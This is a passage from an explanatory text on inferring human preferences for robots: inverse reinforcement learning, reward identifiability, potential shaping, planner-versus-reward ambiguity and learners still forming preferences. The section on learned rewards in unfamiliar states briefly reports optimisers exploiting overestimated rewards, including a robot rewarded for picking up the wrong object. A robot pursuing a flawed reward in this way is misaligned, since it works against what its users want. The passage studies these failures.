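RLSP also requires exact dynamics and suitable features in advance. Deep RLSP learns the features and the backward models, but it still needs a simulator, and Lindner and colleagues found it hard to train backward models that were accurate enough. Errors in these models compound from step to step, which is why the simulated past is so short. Ten steps may be enough for a robot to get onto one leg, but people take much longer to get a room the way they like it.

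The assumption about opportunities is easy to get wrong in a home. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to tidy it. A robot that overestimates his free time would conclude that he likes the mess. A person's mistaken beliefs can also mislead the robot. If someone keeps an old thermometer without knowing that it contains mercury, the robot may infer that she doesn't mind having mercury in the house.

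Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air, but RLSP would not infer this preference because the air contains oxygen regardless of what people do. Both algorithms also treat the state as the work of one person. In a shared flat, the vase may be intact because one flatmate would be furious if it broke, while the others step round it only to avoid an argument.

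## What limited observations leave undecided about preferences

A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Recordings of behaviour rarely meet this condition. For example, watching the vase in the shared flat for another year would not show which flatmate cares about it. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, but some affects what a robot would do in a new situation.

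### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a woman can go from home to her office directly or through a café. Reaching the office is worth 10 to her and ends the trip. She counts a reward that comes one step later at 90% of its value, so her discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The direct route is worth 10, and the route through the café is worth 9.

*Potential shaping* produces other rewards that fit her behaviour equally well. It takes any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

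$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let $\Phi$ be 20 at the café and 0 at home and at the office.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 10 | 10 |
| Home to café | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Café to office | 10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Whole trip, direct | 10 | 10 |
| Whole trip, by the café | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 |

Under the shaped reward, she loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it, but her ranking of complete routes stays the same. If $\Phi$ is 0 where the trip ends, the added terms along any route sum to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which her choices can't change.

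*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes another source of ambiguity, called redistribution. Suppose a driver has to choose her route before she can see whether a traffic light on it is green, which it is half the time. A reward of 1 whatever the light shows has the same average as a reward of 3 for green and −1 for red, so she would make the same choices under both. The reward for outcomes that never happen could be anything.

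They prove that if a person is Boltzmann-rational, two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for another common model, maximum causal entropy, in which a person values keeping her choices random as well as collecting reward. Perfectly optimal behaviour fits a wider range of rewards, because it shows which option is best but not by how much. If a Boltzmann-rational person takes the better of two options 88% of the time, an observer who knows how noisy her choices are can work out how much better it is. A perfectly optimal person would take the better option every time, however small the difference.

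This ambiguity is harmless for the two noisy models if the robot acts in the same environment with the same discount factor, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order. For the optimal model, the rewards that fit have the same best policies but usually rank the others differently.

The choice between these rewards matters when conditions change. Suppose the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.7. Under the original reward, the route through the café is worth 7, and the robot goes straight to the office. Under the shaped reward, that route is worth 18 − 7 = 11, so the robot goes to the café. Similarly, if the traffic light is now red three-quarters of the time, the two rewards that both averaged 1 now average 1 and 0.

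Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny change in the dynamics can have this effect, and so can a tiny change in the discount factor if actions affect what happens. For any observed behaviour, the rewards that fit it include some that differ as much as possible in the new setting. With $\Phi = 200$ at the café, for example, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 sends the robot there. This is a worst case, and a learner that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to choose a reward this extreme. A learner could also assume that arriving at a place has the same value wherever she came from. That would rule out the shaped reward, under which reaching the office is worth 10 from home and −10 from the café, but the recording of her trips does not support that assumption over any other.

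### Options that the recording does not show

Suppose a camera records a woman taking the stairs every day. She may like exercise, or the lift may be broken. The recording shows where she went, but not whether she had other options or which ones she rejected. It also doesn't show how much effort the climb took, just as a record of a van's position doesn't show which gear the driver chose.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to make assumptions about options explicit. They treat what a person does as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A *grounding* function $\psi$ translates each option into a course of events, which a reward function $r$ can score. The probability of her choice is then

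$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that she picks the better option more reliably.

A person who can switch off a robot chooses between doing so and doing nothing. If she switches it off, the robot stays where it is for the rest of the task, and if she does nothing, it carries on with its plan. When she switches it off, the robot can therefore infer that she prefers the first outcome to the second. Rejected options matter for instructions too. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stay still.

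A person making a comparison sees both options, but an observer of a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For example, suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether she prefers the stairs or the lift, the one she prefers is worth 2 more to her, and $\beta = 1$. If both are available, she takes the one she prefers 88% of the time. The table shows the robot's probability that she prefers the stairs after seeing her climb them several times in a row.

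| Climbs in a row | Robot is certain that the lift works | Robot allows a 10% chance that it was broken throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 85% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 63% |

If the lift is broken, the climbs are no evidence of her taste, yet after five climbs the first robot is almost certain that she prefers stairs. The second robot becomes less sure as the climbs continue. Even a woman who prefers stairs would take a working lift 12% of the time, so 20 climbs without one lift ride suggest that the lift is broken. With still more climbs, the second robot's probability that she prefers stairs would return to its initial 50%.

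Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about a person's options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward. A brief look at the lift would show whether the person could have used it, but a robot with only archived stairwell video cannot check.

### Preferences and mistakes

Even an observer who knows every option a person had must decide which of the person's choices were mistakes. Someone who puts off writing a report until the last night may enjoy working under pressure, or they may have wanted to start earlier and failed to.

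*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ explains her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the observer already knows her policy and her environment perfectly, so watching her further would add no information.

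Any reward function can then be part of an explanation, because some planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. If the observer assumes nothing about how rational the person is, then whatever the robot does, her reward could be one under which the robot's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this does not help. They construct three explanations that fit any behaviour:

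| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always produces her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other |

Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward has to produce the same behaviour. A sensible explanation would also have to distinguish her mistakes from her wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to make it longer.

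Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation. If a woman steps round a vase because she wants it intact, her behaviour can be explained at nearly the same length by saying that she wants it broken and reliably does the opposite of what would break it. A robot that acted on the second explanation would break the vase for her.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such languages unreasonable but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

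A preference for simple theories works well in physics, even though a physicist could split a theory into laws and starting conditions in equally absurd ways, for instance by putting the whole history of the universe into the laws. The argument against relying on simplicity may therefore seem too strong. However, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. The choice does matter for preferences, because a robot that tries to satisfy a reward will do very different things if the sign is wrong. Simplicity may therefore be enough for predicting a person but not for helping her. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between predicting what people do and finding out what they want in order to provide it.

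Another reply is that an observer does not have to consider every conceivable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which say what counts as a mistake and do not come from the observations. People apparently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds in assumptions of this kind. Its model allows for false beliefs and a tendency to give in to immediate temptations, and infers both, along with preferences, from an agent's movements in a simple grid world. A few actions often fitted several explanations, and the model could reproduce the range of explanations people gave for the same movements. In simple, familiar situations, agreement with human judges is reasonable evidence that an explanation is correct,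 though the judges could share a misconception.

### How much a wrong model matters

Suppose a woman watches a film worth 10 to her tonight instead of waiting a day for one worth 12, because her discount factor is 0.8 and 0.8 × 12 is only 9.6. An observer who assumes that she is perfectly rational and has a discount factor of 0.95 will conclude that the second film is worth at most 10.5 to her.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors of this kind are tolerable. The table covers cases where the observer has unlimited data and the robot acts in the same environment.

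| The observer assumes | In fact | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational choices | she is, but with a different $\beta$ | the order of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational choices | she follows another rule, but may take any action and is most likely to take the best | the best policies |
| Boltzmann-rational choices | her discount factor or the dynamics differ slightly | nothing for certain |
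| Perfectly optimal choices | she follows any other rule | nothing for certain |

They also show that a very small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward. Their proof uses rewards that are almost zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice, so the result is less worrying than it sounds. The results about discounting and dynamics apply to nearly any model of behaviour, including more realistic ones.

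*Human irrationality* (2021) compares several kinds of irrational behaviour and finds that assuming rationality can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the starting beliefs. But with a correct model, irrational behaviour can contain additional information about the reward, as the noisy chooser's 88% did.

Learning a person's biases from data would avoid having to specify them by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this with neural networks as planners. In the easier version, the networks first learned from demonstrations with known rewards. Learning the biases helped somewhat, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurt much more. A slightly wrong model with exact planning worked better, so the planner's quality was an obstacle, as was the lack of a theory of human error.

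### People who are still learning

The standard models also assume that a person's behaviour follows a fixed rule. But someone choosing films may still be finding out what she likes, and someone operating a new robot may be getting better at it during the recording.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse an observer who sees a learner's actions but not her rewards. In one version, they assume only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average shortfall compared with the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as her by always predicting that her last choice was the best. If the best choice depends on the situation, the observer uses her last choice in the same situation.

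But the observer cannot recover the rest of her preferences. If she settles on thrillers after trying a few films, the record could look the same whether she finds comedies almost as good or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any prediction method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error in the predicted reward grows in proportion to time.

In the other version, the learner's choices become Boltzmann-rational as her own estimates of the rewards improve, so the frequencies of her choices show how much more she values one option than another. If she eventually chooses thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, then with $\beta = 1$ a thriller is worth $\ln(70/20) \approx 1.25$ more to her than a comedy, and a comedy $\ln(20/10) \approx 0.69$ more than a documentary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks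 over time, but they have only a conjecture about predicting her action probabilities.

People's choices while they are still learning can reveal preferences that their settled behaviour hides. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button. A learner who doesn't know it will tend to press the same button again after getting an apple if she prefers apples, and to switch if she prefers bananas.

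They also simulated four rewards that differed only by potential shaping. A settled Boltzmann-rational agent behaved identically under all of them, so even 500 demonstrations could not show which was correct. When the observer watched a learner whose choices were fairly consistent, it identified the right reward with near certainty. The café example suggests a reason, since the immediate reward of 18 would tempt a learner who judges each step mainly by its immediate reward back to the café until she had learned about the −10 that follows.

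To infer the preferences of someone who is still learning, an observer has to know that the person is learning. In a grid world with 25 possible rewards, an observer who assumed the learner had stopped learning gave the correct reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Wrong assumptions about how the learner learned did less damage. For one type of learner, the correct reward still received a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of incorrect settings for the learning process. The misleading evidence came mostly from the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting demonstrators practise before recording them. All the learners were simulated, so these results do not show how well the same models would fit people.

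### Learned rewards in unfamiliar states

When a cloned policy reaches states the expert did not visit, it is usually by accident, and its training data do not show what to do there. A learned reward function assigns a reward to every unfamiliar state, but that reward may be wrong. A robot that maximises the learned reward will then seek out states where it is overestimated.

Suppose a robot compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its predicted reward for each has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. If the standard deviation is only 0.1 for half of the plans, because they resemble the training data, the robot will almost always choose from the unfamiliar half.

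This happened to the real robot that trained with RoboReward's scores and was rewarded for picking up the wrong object. T-REX's score of zero on the game Hero may be another case, although the agent could have failed for other reasons. In the RoboScape-R experiments, the scores in an unfamiliar scene were meaningless even before any robot had optimised them.

A low average error on held-out data does not rule out such failures. If all rewards are close to zero, a reward function and its opposite differ very little in squared error, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore propose a measure that removes the effects of potential shaping and redistribution, rescales both rewards to the same size and computes the distance between them. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward does little damage according to the other, but only for one set of dynamics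 and one discount factor. The calculation requires the true reward, so it is useful for testing methods in simulation but not for checking a robot in someone's home.

A reward can also fail because it leaves something out, such as the vase. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward based on only some of the features a person cares about can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

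### Ways to reduce the ambiguity

Seeing the same person in different environments can rule out some rewards. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed this in 2021 for behaviour that follows the maximum causal entropy model and rewards that depend on the state and action. In the earlier example, if the traffic light were red more often, the woman's behaviour would show whether she minds red lights. New roads would not distinguish between the café rewards, because potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under any dynamics. Watching her on a day when she cares much less about what happens later, and so has a different discount factor, could distinguish between them. New environments also cannot solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since a planner that reverses her wishes can do so in any environment.

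Comparisons remove the doubt about which options she had. Jeon and colleagues note that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison divides the possible weights into two regions, and an error-free answer rules one out. Short clips can also reveal differences that complete trips hide. The original reward favours the clip from home to the office over the one from home to the café by 10 to 0, while the shaped reward favours the café clip by 18 to 10. This works only if she judges what happens in the clip and not what she expects to happen next. Robometer ranked attempts better when comparisons were added, which is more direct evidence that they help, although it concerns task success and not a person's deeper preferences.

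The robot can also choose what feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues propose picking the kind that should reduce its uncertainty most, after allowing for the person's time. Watching her climb the stairs again while the lift is broken provides no information about whether she prefers the stairs or the lift. Asking which she would choose if both were available provides about half a bit, if her answer is as reliable as her behaviour. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most useful feedback at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for refining its estimate.

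Some ambiguity will remain, and the robot can account for it by keeping a range of possible rewards instead of only the most likely one. Suppose ten rewards are equally likely, and a shortcut across a lawn is worth 1 under nine of them and −20 under the other. The shortcut's average value is −1.1, so a robot that averages over all ten stays on the path. Jeon and colleagues recommend the same caution when a designer writes the reward by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants in the situations she had in mind, which leaves the robot uncertain about the rest.

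This caution works only if the range of explanations includes one close to the truth. The robot that was certain the lift worked also kept a probability for each explanation, but after five climbs it put the probability that she preferred the lift below 1 in 20,000.
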